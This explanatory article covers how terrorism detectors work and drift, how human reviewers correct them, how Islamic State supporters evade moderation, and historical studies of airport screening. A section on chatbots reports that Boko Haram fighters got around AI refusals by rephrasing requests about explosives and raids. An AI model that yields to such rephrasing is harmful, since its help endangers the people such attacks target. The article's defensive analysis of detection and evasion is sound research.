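# Human correction of terrorism detectors as tactics change

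## What does a terrorism detector do, and how does it go out of date?

A terrorism detector is an automated system that flags items or people for suspected links to terrorism. The items are mostly posts, images, videos and accounts on online platforms, and the people are mostly travellers screened by border and aviation authorities. Detectors exist because there is too much material for any workforce to read. Facebook users share about 694,000 stories a minute, and the platform removed more than 56 million items of terrorist propaganda in 2022, according to Macdonald, Mattheis and Wells in *Using Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning to Identify Terrorist Content Online*.

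A detector reflects what terrorist activity looked like when somebody last worked on it. As groups change their names, slogans and habits, and platforms gain new users, the detector gets worse even if nobody changes it. The usual remedy is to keep a human in the loop, which means people check the detector's decisions and their verdicts can change how it behaves later. Most of the public evidence on how this works comes from online content. Passenger screening is far more secretive, so the examples from it are less detailed.

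### Matching, rules and trained classifiers

The simplest detectors compare new material with material that somebody has already judged. In hash matching, a platform computes a hash of every upload, a short string of data that can identify a file, and checks it against a list of hashes of known terrorist files. One such list belongs to the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), an industry body that had 39 member platforms at the end of 2025. GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026) describes how members use the list. A member platform finds a terrorist video, hashes it and submits the hash, which is added to the shared database if the video fits GIFCT's criteria. If a user later uploads the same video to a second platform, that platform computes the hash, finds the match and sends the video to a human reviewer, who confirms the match and applies the platform's own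 policy. Adding a hash does not by itself remove anything from another member's site.

At the end of 2025, the database held about 2.4 million hashes for about 408,000 distinct items, nearly all images and videos. Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that helps platforms deal with terrorist content, keeps its own smaller list. The organisation's *Understanding hash list sizes* reports 213,512 hashed pieces of content.

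How well matching detects altered copies depends on the type of hash. With a cryptographic hash, as Macdonald and colleagues explain, changing the colour of one pixel produces a completely different value, and the match fails. Platforms therefore tend to use perceptual hashes, which capture a file's main visual features, so that images that look alike have similar hashes. Someone then has to decide how similar two hashes must be to count as a match. Both types of hash can find only copies of material that people have already found.

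Secure Flight, a programme of the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA), compares airline passenger records with various watch lists, according to *Automated Targeting System*, a page by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group. The programme uses a traveller's identifying details for matching, as a video detector uses a hash.

Hand-written rules can flag items and people that aren't already known. Someone writes a condition, and the system flags whatever meets it. US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) runs a system like this. DHS's *Automated Targeting System* (2017) describes it as a decision support tool that compares information on travellers and cargo with law enforcement and intelligence data, using "risk-based scenarios and assessments". According to an article on the legal site Just Security, CBP and the TSA draw on "patterns of suspicious activity"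 to write the rules, which cover anything from smuggled farm produce to terrorism.

An online rule can be as short as one hashtag. In May 2021 Facebook deleted posts reporting that Israeli forces had stormed the Al-Aqsa Mosque in Jerusalem, because #AlAqsa was on a list of blocked hashtags. Macdonald and colleagues cite the case as an example of over-enforcement. It also shows how rules work in general. Anyone can read a rule and see exactly why it fired, and it applies to everyone who meets its condition.

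A trained classifier learns its condition from examples instead of having a person write it. People label many examples as terrorist or not, and a learning algorithm works out which features go with which label. The model can then judge an item that nobody has seen before, which a hash list cannot. Facebook has used such a model on posts that may signal support for Islamic State or al-Qaeda. An equivalent for passengers is hard to find. The published accounts of American screening describe lists, scenarios and rules. EPIC mentions that Secure Flight data are also used to score travellers, but either a learning algorithm or an official could have set the weights. A classifier for travellers would presumably use travel records as its input and the outcomes of past investigations as its labels, and it would have very few true cases to learn from.

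### Scores, thresholds and errors

A classifier rarely gives a plain yes or no. It gives a score, a number that rises with the estimated chance that the item is terrorist, and the operator picks a threshold above which something happens. There can be several thresholds. In Facebook's case the system automatically removed posts with a very high score, while posts with a merely high one went to the front of the line for human review. The prediction and the action are separate pieces of machinery, as Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) makes clear: one model estimates what a post is, and another system decides whether to delete it, demote it or pass it to a reviewer. (Meta is Facebook's parent company.)

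A detector can make two kinds of error at any threshold. A false positive is an innocent item or person that it flags, and a missed detection is a terrorist item or person that it does not flag. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Meta illustrates this with an example from health misinformation that also applies to terrorism detection. A screenshot of a false post makes the same false claim, even with a computer's menu bar along the top. Another image looks almost identical to the original post, but two changed words make it accurate. A system loose enough to catch the screenshot risks removing the accurate version too, while a stricter one may miss the screenshot.

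Two ratios describe how well a detector performs. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are true cases, and recall is the share of all true cases that the detector flags. Neither means much without the base rate, which is the share of true cases among everything the detector examines and is tiny in terrorism.

Suppose a platform receives one million items a day and 100 of them are terrorist content, a base rate of 0.01%. Suppose also that its detector flags 90% of the terrorist items (its recall) and 0.1% of the innocent ones.

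| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorist items | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Innocent items | about 1,000 | about 998,900 | 999,900 |
| All items | about 1,090 | about 998,910 | 1,000,000 |

Precision is 90 divided by about 1,090, or roughly 8%. Eleven out of every twelve flags point at somebody innocent, from a detector whose two headline rates both sound excellent. Written out in general:

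precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

The false positive rate is the share of innocent items that get flagged, here 0.1%. People easily confuse it with the share of flags that are false, which is about 92% in this example. By the formula, the operator would have to cut the false positive rate elevenfold, from 0.1% to about 0.009%, to make half of the flags correct at the same recall.

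Overall accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is nearly useless for judging a terrorism detector. The detector in the example is right about 99.9% of the time, but one that never flags anything would be right 99.99% of the time.

Real figures of this kind are scarce, and the ones that companies publish often measure something else. According to Facebook documents leaked in 2021 and cited by Macdonald and colleagues, 77% of the Arabic-language content that the company removed for promoting terrorism was removed wrongly. That is a precision of 23% for removals in one language, and it doesn't measure recall. Meta's *How technology detects violations* (2023) reports that, for most categories of violation, the company's technology finds more than 90% of content before anyone reports it. This percentage isn't recall either, because it covers only content that Meta acted on and leaves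 out terrorist posts that neither the technology nor any user noticed.

### What changes when a detector drifts

Write x for everything the detector receives about a case (the words of a post, the pixels of an image, a traveller's itinerary) and y for the correct answer, terrorist or innocent. The joint distribution P(x, y) gives the probability of meeting each combination of the two. A detector built at time t fits P(x, y) as it stood at time t, and trouble can start when the distribution at some later time u is different:

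P_t(x, y) ≠ P_u(x, y)

The same x can have two answers, so we use probabilities instead of a fixed rule that maps each x to its answer. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (Webb, Hyde and colleagues, 2015) makes this point about machine learning in general, and it clearly applies to terrorist content. EU law exempts material disseminated for journalism, education, art or research, or to counter terrorism. An execution video may therefore be terrorist content on a supporter's account but lawful in a news report, and a detector that receives only the video file cannot distinguish the two cases.

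The joint distribution of cases x and answers y can be factored in two ways. *Learning under Concept Drift* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) uses P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x), the mix of cases times the probability of each answer given the case. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) uses P(x, y) = P(y) × P(x | y), the base rate times what terrorist and innocent cases each look like. These four factors are the parts of the distribution that can change.

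A change in P(x) is a change in the mix of cases. For example, a platform may become popular in a new country, so that posts in a dialect that was rare in the training data become common. Lu and colleagues note that researchers often call this virtual drift, because the posts mean what they did before and the correct boundary between the classes stays where it was. It can still make a detector less accurate, because a real classifier only approximates that boundary, and the approximation is worst where it had few training examples. In the invented example, suppose 50,000 of the million daily items are in the dialect, and the detector wrongly flags 1.05% of those and 0.05% of the rest. That gives 525 plus 475 false alarms, the same 1,000 as before. If the dialect's share doubles to 100,000 items, false alarms rise to 1,500 a day and precision falls to about 6%, even if the 100 terrorist items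 do not change.

A change in P(y) is a change in the base rate. Suppose that after an attack the number of terrorist items doubles to 200 a day, but they look like the previous week's items. The detector correctly flags 180 of them and still makes 1,000 false flags, so precision rises to about 15%. In a quiet month with 50 terrorist items a day, precision falls to about 4%. Recall and the false positive rate stay the same throughout, so an operator who watches only precision would wrongly conclude that the detector had improved and then broken down.

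When P(y | x) changes, the same evidence supports a different answer. Macdonald and colleagues quote an example from the researchers Miriam Fernandez and Harith Alani. A classifier trained while an armed group holds certain towns may learn that the towns' names are a reliable sign of radical content. After the group loses the towns, people still write about them, but the writers are more often residents and reporters, and the names may even become a sign of innocent content. The definition of terrorist content can also change. GIFCT's database originally took only images and videos from entities on the UN Security Council's sanctions list for al-Qaeda and Islamic State. In 2019 GIFCT added footage that attackers had recorded or streamed of their own violence. After a 2021 review it also added attackers' manifestos and branded propaganda in formats such as PDF, which changed the right answer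 for a given manifesto under its rules.

These categories overlap. Webb and colleagues point out that P(y) cannot change unless P(x) or P(y | x) changes too. The base-rate example illustrates this, because precision is the probability that a case is terrorist given that the detector flagged it, which is a P(y | x) with the flag as x. Concept drift also has no settled definition. Webb and colleagues and Lu and colleagues both use the term for any change in the joint distribution, but a narrower meaning is more useful for terrorism. From here on, concept drift means a change in P(y | x), and drift alone means any change in the data that makes a detector less accurate.

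The narrower meaning is useful because it covers the changes that people are generally needed to find. Software can detect a change in P(x) from the raw data, without labels. Detecting a change in P(y | x) typically requires labelled data, according to *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2026). The town's name may appear as often as before, and somebody has to read the posts to find out that they now mean something else. The change may also affect only a small part of the data. Webb and colleagues give the example of a new type of financial fraud that appears while all the old types continue unchanged. A new extremist group with its own symbols would have the same effect, and an average over all content would barely change.

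### Sudden, gradual and recurring drift

Drift also varies in timing. In sudden drift, one distribution replaces another more or less at once. For example, on December 16, 2025, an attacker in Odintsovo, near Moscow, live-streamed a stabbing. The footage was new, so no list contained it and no classifier had trained on it. By the end of the year, GIFCT's database held 6,652 hashes labeled with that incident.

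Cerqueira and colleagues define gradual drift as a change in which the old and new patterns coexist while cases come increasingly from the new one. An example would be a movement that swaps one slogan for another over several months. Cerqueira and colleagues call it incremental drift when a single pattern evolves continuously, though it's doubtful that anyone watching a platform could reliably tell the two apart. Gradual drift is hard for an operator to notice because no single day looks alarming.

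Recurring drift brings an old pattern back, for instance when supporters recirculate footage on the anniversary of an attack. Lu and colleagues observe that this requires finding the best-matching old pattern quickly, whereas other kinds of drift require learning a new one. An operator who trains a detector only on last month's data leaves out the older examples it needs to recognize the returning pattern. Hash lists should work well here because a file's hash doesn't change over time, but GIFCT notes that members may withdraw hashes once their retention period for the original file ends.

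A detector can also make the opposite mistake of adapting to a pattern that takes over very briefly and then disappears, which Webb and colleagues call blip drift. For a few days after an attack, huge numbers of innocent people will post the attacker's name. A detector that adapts to those days and does not adapt back may end up worse than one that ignored them.

### Adversarial drift

The changes described so far could happen without anyone intending them. Adversarial drift is caused by people who change their behaviour to avoid the detector. *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (Sethi and Kantardzic, 2018), which deals with cybersecurity data, separates it from ordinary drift by three features: only the malicious cases change; the change depends on the detector in use, because the adversary probes it and learns what it lets through; and the change is aimed at making that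 detector fail.

The way tactics drift depends on the detector. If supporters of a banned group find that posts with the group's name disappear, they try different spellings until one stays up, and then they all use it. If the platform had relied on image matching instead, they would have left the spelling alone and edited their pictures. The operator's choice of detector therefore partly determines where the next drift will appear, and Sethi and Kantardzic draw the hopeful conclusion that a designer has some control over it. They also warn that general-purpose methods for noticing drift treat it as independent of the detector, which leaves those methods open to evasion too.

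The condition that only malicious cases change probably doesn't strictly hold for terrorism. Ordinary users also respell words to get past moderation, and extremists pick up new language for reasons unrelated to detectors, such as following the news and popular culture. It is hard to measure how much of the observed change is evasion.

### The correction loop

Whatever the cause of the drift, the repair follows the same basic steps: flag, review, label, retrain and release. The cases the detector flags go into a review queue. Meta's *How review teams work* describes reviewers evaluating the posts in their assigned queues one by one. In the invented example, the day's queue holds about 1,090 items, of which about 1,000 are innocent. It does not include the ten terrorist items the detector missed, unless a user reported one.

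The reviewer's verdict becomes a label, and its use depends on the type of detector. The operator adds or removes a hash if the detector is a hash list, and somebody rewrites the condition if it is a rule. A classifier has to be retrained on examples that include the new labels. Meta says the technology becomes more accurate after learning from thousands of human decisions.

The new version is then released. Some systems retrain and update themselves automatically, and Macdonald and colleagues caution that this leaves people no opportunity to check the consequences before they affect users. In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta says that it compares the decisions of its new, more advanced AI systems with those of its most experienced reviewers, deploys a system only if it consistently beats existing methods, and continues to monitor it afterwards. Once the new version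 is live, the content it flags goes into the next queue.

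## How does terrorist activity change, and how much of the change is evasion?

Nobody has published a figure for how much of the change in terrorist activity is evasion. Researchers who watch supporters of Islamic State online have catalogued many ways of hiding from a detector, most of them years old. They also keep finding undisguised official propaganda that platforms have left up. Much of the change would have happened without detectors, including changes in the events people post about, the jokes they borrow, and the legal status of the groups they support.

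These are different problems for anyone correcting a detector. When supporters adopt a new disguise, reviewers have to find examples of it and label them. When an old, undisguised video is still online, more labels probably won't help, because people judged that video long ago. When a government takes a group off its terrorist list, some labels that reviewers supplied in good faith become wrong.

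### What evasion changes in the input

Most of the public detail comes from three studies of jihadist supporters on social media. *The Propaganda Pipeline* (Ayad, 2020) tracked 288 accounts in a pro-Islamic State network on Facebook for about three months. It was done for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation that studies extremism, and now serves mainly as a baseline. *The TikTok Caliphate* (Karo, Divon and Hallinan, 2026) collected more than 300 videos between January and July 2024. Karo opened an anonymous research account, searched in English and Arabic for hashtags and emojis associated with jihadist groups, and liked the results so that TikTok would recommend more. *Coordinating Through Chaos* (Ayad, 2026) followed Islamic State supporters for a month between December 2025 and January 2026. Its sample of about 500 accounts, channels and websites included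 350 accounts on Facebook and 50 each on TikTok and Instagram, with the rest on messaging apps and the open web.

These researchers could see what stayed online but had no access to any platform's detector, so the effect of each method on a detector's input is partly inference.

Altering text is the earliest and best-documented method of evasion. Supporters break up or respell the words they expect a platform to look for, in ways that human readers still understand. This defeats a keyword rule because the rule matches only an exact string. A trained classifier may lose one clue but still have the rest of the sentence to analyze.

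Supporters also blur or cover flags, faces and logos. A perceptual hash tolerates some alteration, so the altered image may still match, depending on the operator's threshold. A classifier that relies on a logo loses its best evidence. Karo and colleagues point out that human moderators can also miss a blurred figure if they lack the background knowledge. A reviewer who wrongly clears an item also adds a wrong label to the correction loop. The blur itself is a weak clue, since platforms also blur upsetting material.

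The same thing happens with sound. Jihadist groups record their own nasheeds, or Islamic vocal chants, as propaganda. The TikTok study found distorted versions of known Islamic State and al-Qaeda songs, and a track filed under an unrelated title. Distortion changes the audio signal that a matching system compares, while a false title changes only the text attached to the track. The title may matter as much as the sound because, according to Karo and colleagues, automated moderation still relies heavily on text.

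Emojis let supporters leave out the incriminating word. Ayad's 2026 report describes pro-Islamic State "news" outlets that gave followers a list of 47 emojis to use as code. The operator of a text detector can't simply write a rule against an ordinary symbol, because most people who use it mean something else. The black flag, which was the emoji Karo and colleagues found most often, can be a plain expression of faith, and so can the raised index finger. Karo and colleagues also report that when Meta banned the red triangle emoji as a stand-in for Hamas, pro-Palestinian and digital rights advocates objected that it expressed resistance and not terrorism.

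A delayed reveal puts something harmless before the unaltered terrorist material. This changes the video's opening or preview image, so the video may get past a detector that checks only those parts. Ayad found one Islamic State video on Instagram that opened on a still picture and had more than 111,000 views.

Supporters can disguise terrorist material by giving it the format of innocent content. In 2020 they put the branding of mainstream news outlets over Islamic State footage, according to BBC News' *ISIS 'still evading detection on Facebook', report says*. One video opened with a clip from France 24, followed by 49 minutes of Islamic State material. Facebook had been trying to stop removing genuine news reports that contained Islamic State excerpts, and the supporters hoped to exploit that. If this worked, a correction meant to reduce false positives had also caused missed detections.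 Both the TikTok study and the 2026 ISD report describe execution videos rebuilt inside the game Roblox, which contain none of the original footage and so leave a hash list with nothing to match.

Supporters who move to a replacement account post the same content, but the detector receives different information about the sender, such as the account's age, past violations and connections. They often set up the backup account in advance and advertise it in their profile. Some take over other people's accounts, which come with an innocent history. One of the largest Telegram channels in Ayad's 2026 sample, with more than 286,000 subscribers, appears to have started as a record of a married couple's life.

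Finally, supporters can move to another platform, leaving the detector with only a link or nothing at all. Supporters who lose channels elsewhere fall back on SimpleX and Element, two encrypted messaging apps, because the risk of takedown there seems low. Sympathisers also copy material in from other platforms, and they post most of the Islamic State content on TikTok, according to the Global Network on Extremism and Technology (GNET). Shared hashes should help against such copies, but Karo and colleagues note that TikTok is not a member of GIFCT.

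### How much does the disguise matter?

Listing disguises doesn't show how often they work. Ayad began a 2020 study by citing Facebook's figure that it had found 99% of terrorism-related posts before anybody reported them, about 26 million pieces of content over two years, and asking about the remaining 1%. But such a figure leaves out posts that neither the software nor any user noticed, and those are the posts needed to study evasion.

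Facebook caught more of the network's accounts than the headline about evasion suggests. It took down 70% of them during the study, and it told BBC News that it had removed more than 250 before it received the research and the other 30 since. The network kept going because it replaced accounts quickly. ISD's researchers believed that one user ran 90 of the 288. Facebook was catching accounts but failing to keep out the user behind many of them, and a better classifier for posts might not have changed that.

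In October 2025, Karo and colleagues rechecked the 300-odd TikTok videos they had bookmarked and found 25 still up. TikTok's moderators may have removed the rest, or users may have deleted their own videos or lost their accounts for other reasons. The team had no independent record to show which, and they say they can't tell how common or successful any of the techniques is. They also couldn't have calculated a success rate from this sample, because it included only videos that had stayed up long enough to appear in a feed.

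The 2026 ISD report bears most directly on this question, and it suggests that evasion explains less of the change than one might expect. Ayad writes that the supporters' toolbox "is unchanged but continues to succeed". Broken-up text, blurred logos and spare accounts appear in the BBC's account of 2020 and again six years later. Supporters would have had to drop these methods if platforms had learned to catch them reliably, so their continued use suggests that supporters were under little pressure to adapt.

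Much of the material was undisguised. One account with more than 6,000 followers posted five official videos in full, one with the group's branding clearly visible. On Facebook, Bengali-language accounts drew the most engagement with unaltered videos, and individual posts received tens of thousands of views. The researchers found pro-Islamic State accounts on Facebook with simple keyword searches and mapped the users who engaged with them.

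Drift can't explain why an old official video with its original branding stays up, because the video has the same pixels and the same correct label as on the day of its release. More likely, the platform may not run its checks on that kind of upload, a flag may be waiting in a review queue, or the platform's models and reviewers may be weak in the language of the caption. Nobody outside the company can tell which. More labels would help only with the language problem, and they would have to be in Bengali.

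The language gap has also lasted. In 2020 the researchers thought that Albanian, Turkish, Somali, Ethiopian and Indonesian accounts got less moderation than Arabic and English ones. In 2026 Ayad found four linked Kurdish accounts on TikTok, and at least two of them appeared to have survived because they posted in Kurdish. The posts alone don't show whether this was evasion. The account holders may have chosen Kurdish to avoid moderators, or they may have used it because their audience speaks it, in which case the platform had never covered them properly.

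The 2026 sample has its own bias, because keyword searches tend to find people who haven't disguised their keywords. Ayad also capped the sample at 500, knowing that the full network was larger. The report therefore shows that undisguised material survives, but not what share of all misses it accounts for. The tactics weren't entirely "unchanged" either. Ayad describes the apparent use of Facebook's "professional mode", which 105 of the accounts had switched on, as a new tactic. This setting provides detailed audience figures and, in some places, a way to earn money, but has no obvious bearing on detection. Individual accounts were also getting more engagement than ISD had recorded before, and Ayad leaves open whether this was due to weaker moderation, the platforms' own mechanics or some adjustment by supporters.

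### Changes that nobody makes in order to evade

In late January 2026, reports spread that Islamic State detainees were escaping from camps in Syria. Ayad recounts that supporters began to share phone numbers for the escapees, and that some asked for "brothers with pickup trucks". A classifier trained in December would not have learned to treat a request for a pickup truck as a sign of terrorism. The people who posted these requests wanted trucks and weren't trying to evade a detector.

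New conflicts can also change who is involved. *From TikTok to Terrorism*, an analysis of lone attackers in Europe since 7 October 2023, describes people who grew up with digital technology and encountered Islamist content through recommendation algorithms, mostly on TikTok. A detector that relies on contact with known members of a group would probably have little evidence about such people, and again evasion need not be the reason.

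Old material also comes back, which is called recurring drift. One TikTok account in the 2026 ISD sample specialised in clips from the founding years of Islamic State and received more than 283,000 views.

A signal of terrorism can also become common in innocent posts. Indonesian TikTok users have taken up a nasheed associated with al-Qaeda's branch in the Arabian Peninsula as background sound for memes, according to *Jihadi Nasheed on Indonesian TikTok* from VOX-Pol, a network of researchers on online extremism. VOX-Pol describes fragments of jihadi culture spreading without deliberate ideological intent. The audio match is still exact, but it is weaker evidence about the person who posted the video. In the terms used earlier, P(y | x) has changed for that song, and a detector that keeps flagging it will produce more and more false positives, which only somebody who watches the videos can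 notice.

With the borrowed formats described above, evasion is hard to distinguish from other motives. A supporter who puts jihadist audio under a meme to get past moderation may upload nearly the same file as a bored user who does so because the meme is popular. Supporters themselves often have mixed motives. *Engineering the Virtual Caliphate* (Tahir and Jadoon, 2026) describes how Islamic State has embedded itself in gaming, meme culture and music trends to reach the generation that grew up with smartphones. Someone who makes a Roblox video may want teenagers to watch it, and may avoid a hash match only by luck. Karo and colleagues treat memes as an evasion technique but also say that memes extend the reach of a message. The main obstacle to saying how much of the change is evasion is that the answer depends on people's reasons, which the detector's records don't contain.

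Some people fit no category. ISD found 150 TikTok videos in a genre it calls "Slop Jihad", posted by 71 accounts and viewed more than 5.4 million times in total. The videos contain less ideology and more glorification of violence than traditional propaganda. Their makers and viewers include jihadist supporters, but also trolls and fans of mass-casualty attackers of any persuasion. Researchers sometimes call the most extreme part of this scene nihilistic, meaning that people admire or commit violence without a political aim.

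Such material is hard for a detector to classify because both the training labels and the reviewers' instructions usually start from a group or an ideology. If someone who celebrated a far-right attack one week makes a video celebrating a jihadist attack the next, one reviewer may call the video terrorist content because of what it praises. Another may call it a tasteless joke, or graphic violence, and send it to a different team. Both decisions are reasonable under a policy that didn't anticipate the case, but if both go into the training set, they give the classifier contradictory examples.

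### When the definition changes

The correct label can also change when neither the content nor the people do, because what counts as terrorist depends partly on decisions that governments and companies make and sometimes revise.

GIFCT widened its taxonomy, the list of content categories allowed in its shared database, to include attackers' footage and manifestos. The new categories depend on what a person did rather than which organisation they belonged to, so the database can cover a lone attacker who is on no official list.

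Governments remove groups from their terrorist lists as well as adding them. In July 2025 the US State Department revoked its designation of Hay'at Tahrir al-Sham as a foreign terrorist organisation, after the group's leader had become president of Syria. Governments also disagree about which groups to list. Karo and colleagues note that some states designate Hamas and Hezbollah as terrorist entities, while others treat them as resistance movements or political actors. A platform with users in both kinds of state has to choose which position to follow or apply different rules in each. Platforms also change their own policies. In early 2023 TikTok removed explicit references to terrorism from its policies, which, according to the same paper, made enforcement more ambiguous.

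On the invented platform from earlier, the detector flags 90 of the 100 terrorist items uploaded each day. Suppose users also upload 25 manifestos by attackers each day, which the rules allow and the detector ignores. If the platform then extends its definition of terrorist content to cover manifestos, the daily total rises to 125 terrorist items. The detector still catches 90, so its recall falls from 90% to 72%.

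Suppose instead that 30 of the original 100 items support a group that comes off the list, and that the platform decides to permit such posts. The detector was flagging 27 of those 30, and all 27 become false positives. Correct flags fall from 90 to 63 out of about 1,090, and precision falls from about 8% to about 6%. Recall stays at 90%, because the detector catches 63 of the 70 remaining items. In both cases, users behaved as before and the detector was unchanged.

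Both are concept drift in the strict sense, since P(y | x) changed and P(x) did not, so a monitor that watches only the incoming posts would miss them. This kind of drift is easier to handle than the others in at least one way, because somebody announces it. The old labels are harder to deal with. If the operator retrains on every past verdict, the new version learns the old definition. Somebody has to find the affected labels and change them, which requires a record of why each reviewer reached the verdict. An operator who stored only "terrorist" or "innocent" would have to reread the posts to find the ones about a particular group.

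When a group comes off a terrorist list, reversing every label on its content may not be enough. A video of the group killing prisoners could still break a platform's rules on violence, while a post praising its political programme might now be ordinary speech.

### How fast does language go out of date?

None of the studies above measures how quickly a fixed detector of terrorist content loses accuracy. The closest measurement is fairly old and comes from cybersecurity. In *Moving Targets*, Queiroz, Keegan and McKeever (2020) trained classifiers to find posts about exploiting software vulnerabilities, using data from 2010 to 2018. The posts came from two hacker forums, CrackingArena and Garage4Hackers, and the Twitter accounts of 12 security experts, with about 1,700 to 2,000 posts from each source. Three computer scientists labelled every post.

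The design was simple. For each source they took one year of posts, trained a model on the first four months, froze it, and tested it on the remaining eight months in two-month blocks. The model counted words and ignored their order. Because malicious posts were rare, they scored it with average class accuracy:

average class accuracy = (recall on malicious posts + recall on harmless posts) / 2

A model that guesses at random scores 50% on this measure. On Garage4Hackers the score fell from 68% to 56% within the year, so the model lost two-thirds of its advantage over guessing. On CrackingArena the score fell to 59%, from 61% according to the paper's text or 67% according to a table. On Twitter it began and ended at 77%.

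These numbers rest on very few posts. The last Garage4Hackers block held 207 messages, and about 8% of them, roughly 17, were malicious. If the model missed four more of those 17, its score would drop by about 12 points, the entire reported fall. The downward trend on both forums makes pure chance less likely, but the size of the drop is uncertain.

Queiroz and colleagues attribute the decay on the forums to new techniques and new jargon. They think performance on Twitter held steady because posts there were shorter and less varied, and because the experts wrote plainly for a broad audience. Nothing in the study shows that forum members were trying to evade a classifier, and the 12 experts had no reason to. The contrast between forums and Twitter therefore doesn't test evasion, but it does show how a detector may decay within a year in a community that is just talking about new things.

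Every two months, Queiroz and colleagues added a random half of the new posts, with correct labels, to the training data and retrained. Scores on both forums had been falling by about two points per two-month block, but with retraining the trend became flat or very slightly positive. Giving each new post three times the weight of an old one produced the best average result across the three sources. They concede that nobody could label half of a large stream in practice. A platform that receives a million items a day would need 500,000 labels daily.

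### Requests to chatbots

Some changes in activity never reach a content detector. Members of Boko Haram, the jihadist movement based in north-east Nigeria, have used AI chatbots in their operations since 2023, according to *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026), published by the security site Lawfare in December 2026. Juelich interviewed 27 former members in the summer of 2025 and early 2026. The full study is based mainly on 57 interviews with them, according to *Boko Haram used ChatGPT, other AI tools to plan attacks, build bombs* (Mohammed, 2026).

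The former members said factions had created units that specialised in AI and held their own subscriptions, according to Modern Ghana's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror*. They said these units answered fighters' requests about captured weapons, explosives, tactics and the planning of raids.

A detector's input is now a private question to a chatbot rather than a post that thousands of people can see and report. Only the company that runs the chatbot can examine the question, and it may look harmless in isolation. Juelich gives the example of the fighters wanting to know how to jump motorcycles over defensive trenches. A detector that scored one message at a time could catch this request only by also flagging motocross riders. The sequence of requests from one account would be more informative, although a unit that relays questions for many fighters would make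 that sequence harder to interpret.

The fighters used chatbots because the answers were useful, and most of this use wasn't evasion. They did evade refusals, which foreign instructors taught members to get around by phrasing requests differently, a tactic similar to altered text. In HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, Juelich calls for tests against trained groups that "share methods, switch accounts and keep coming back". The Facebook network also switched accounts in 2020.

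Graig Klein, a terrorism researcher at Leiden University, told Modern Ghana that the interviews fit his own findings. He sees AI as a "force multiplier" that makes groups better at what they already do, and thinks it is less likely to produce new kinds of attack. If he is right, attacks may still look much like those investigators know, even where the preparation has moved to places they can't see.

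The interviews are recollections of people who have left the group, and Juelich could speak only to those who trusted her enough to talk. According to ADF Magazine, the interviewees included mid-level commanders and technical specialists who were last involved in 2024. They describe how the chatbots of that time responded, and the companies have since replaced those models.

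## Does a better detector stop attackers or make them change method?

When American airports installed metal detectors in early 1973, hijackings fell sharply and some other kinds of terrorist attack became more common. Researchers have studied this case more closely than any other, although the detectors were physical machines and the data are about half a century old. A metal detector works much like the classifiers described earlier, in that it measures one feature and sounds an alarm when the measurement passes a threshold. The threshold was sometimes too low, and Time's *American Notes Eureka Something Works* reported that some machines reacted to loose change, eyeglass hinges and the lining of cigarette packs. It also reported that hijackers had not taken any domestic airliners in the previous five months.

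### Fewer hijackings, more of other attacks

In *An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijacking, 1960-1976*, the economist William Landes used data up to 1972 to estimate how many hijackings there would have been without compulsory screening if hijackers' risk of arrest had stayed at its 1972 level. He estimated 41 to 67 additional hijackings between 1973 and 1976, compared with the 11 that took place. He also thought the programme's costs looked enormous.

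Hijacking figures alone can't show whether the people who were put off gave up or did something else. Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, therefore examined several types of attack together. Their data were quarterly figures on attacks by transnational terrorists from 1968 to 1988, and they combined two statistical methods. A vector autoregression predicts each type of attack from the recent history of all the types, so it can pick up a rise in kidnappings that follows a fall in hijackings. Intervention analysis adds a variable that switches on when a policy begins. In outline, such a model looks like this:

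y_t = a + A_1 y_(t−1) + … + A_k y_(t−k) + C z_t + e_t

Here y_t lists the number of attacks of each type in quarter t, and a contains a constant for each type. The A terms describe how past attacks of every type affect the current numbers. The variable z_t changes from 0 to 1 when a policy starts, C is the policy's immediate effect on each type, and e_t is the variation the model doesn't explain.

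Enders and Sandler found that metal detectors reduced hijackings and incidents involving diplomats, but increased assassinations, kidnappings and barricade missions, in which attackers seize a place and hold the people inside. Fortifying embassies reduced barricade missions in the long run but increased assassinations. The Reagan administration's "get tough" policy, which included two laws in 1984 and an air raid on Libya in 1986, had no noticeable long-term effect on attacks against American interests.

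Their explanation comes from economics. In the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, Enders compares terrorist groups to firms with scarce resources. If one type of attack starts to require more resources, a rational group will switch to a similar type that doesn't.

Lum, Kennedy and Sherley (2006), in *The Effectiveness of Counter-Terrorism Strategies*, searched more than 20,000 publications on terrorism and found only 354 that even hinted at an evaluation of a policy. They pooled five studies of airport security. According to CrimeSolutions, a US Department of Justice website that rates crime-prevention practices, the pooled results showed about 6 fewer hijackings per period and about 6.8 more attacks of other kinds. Both changes were statistically significant, but the effect on all attacks combined was not.

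The studies counted attacks and did not follow particular groups from one method to another, so we can't conclude from these figures that every prevented hijacking turned into a different attack. Four of the five studies also used data from the same two decades, so they are far from independent tests. A combined effect that isn't significant may still be a real reduction or increase hidden by noisy data.

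### Who did the metal detectors deter?

In *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings*, Dugan, LaFree and Piquero (2005) separated hijackers by motive. They analysed more than 800 attempts from before 1986 and estimated the hazard of a new attempt, roughly the rate at which the next one arrives. Their coefficients imply that the hazard fell by about 61% worldwide after February 1973, and by about 80% for flights leaving American airports. The estimated probability that a hijacking of one of those American flights would succeed also fell, from 30% to 5%.

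The hazard fell by about 63% for hijackings without a terrorist motive and by about 47% for terrorist hijackings, but the second drop wasn't statistically significant. Dugan and colleagues conclude that the policies deterred ordinary hijackers but not terrorists, though they acknowledge that this comparison gives only weak support. Their conclusion is stronger than the data justify, because the sample contained only 123 terrorist hijackings and the gap between the two estimates could easily be due to chance.

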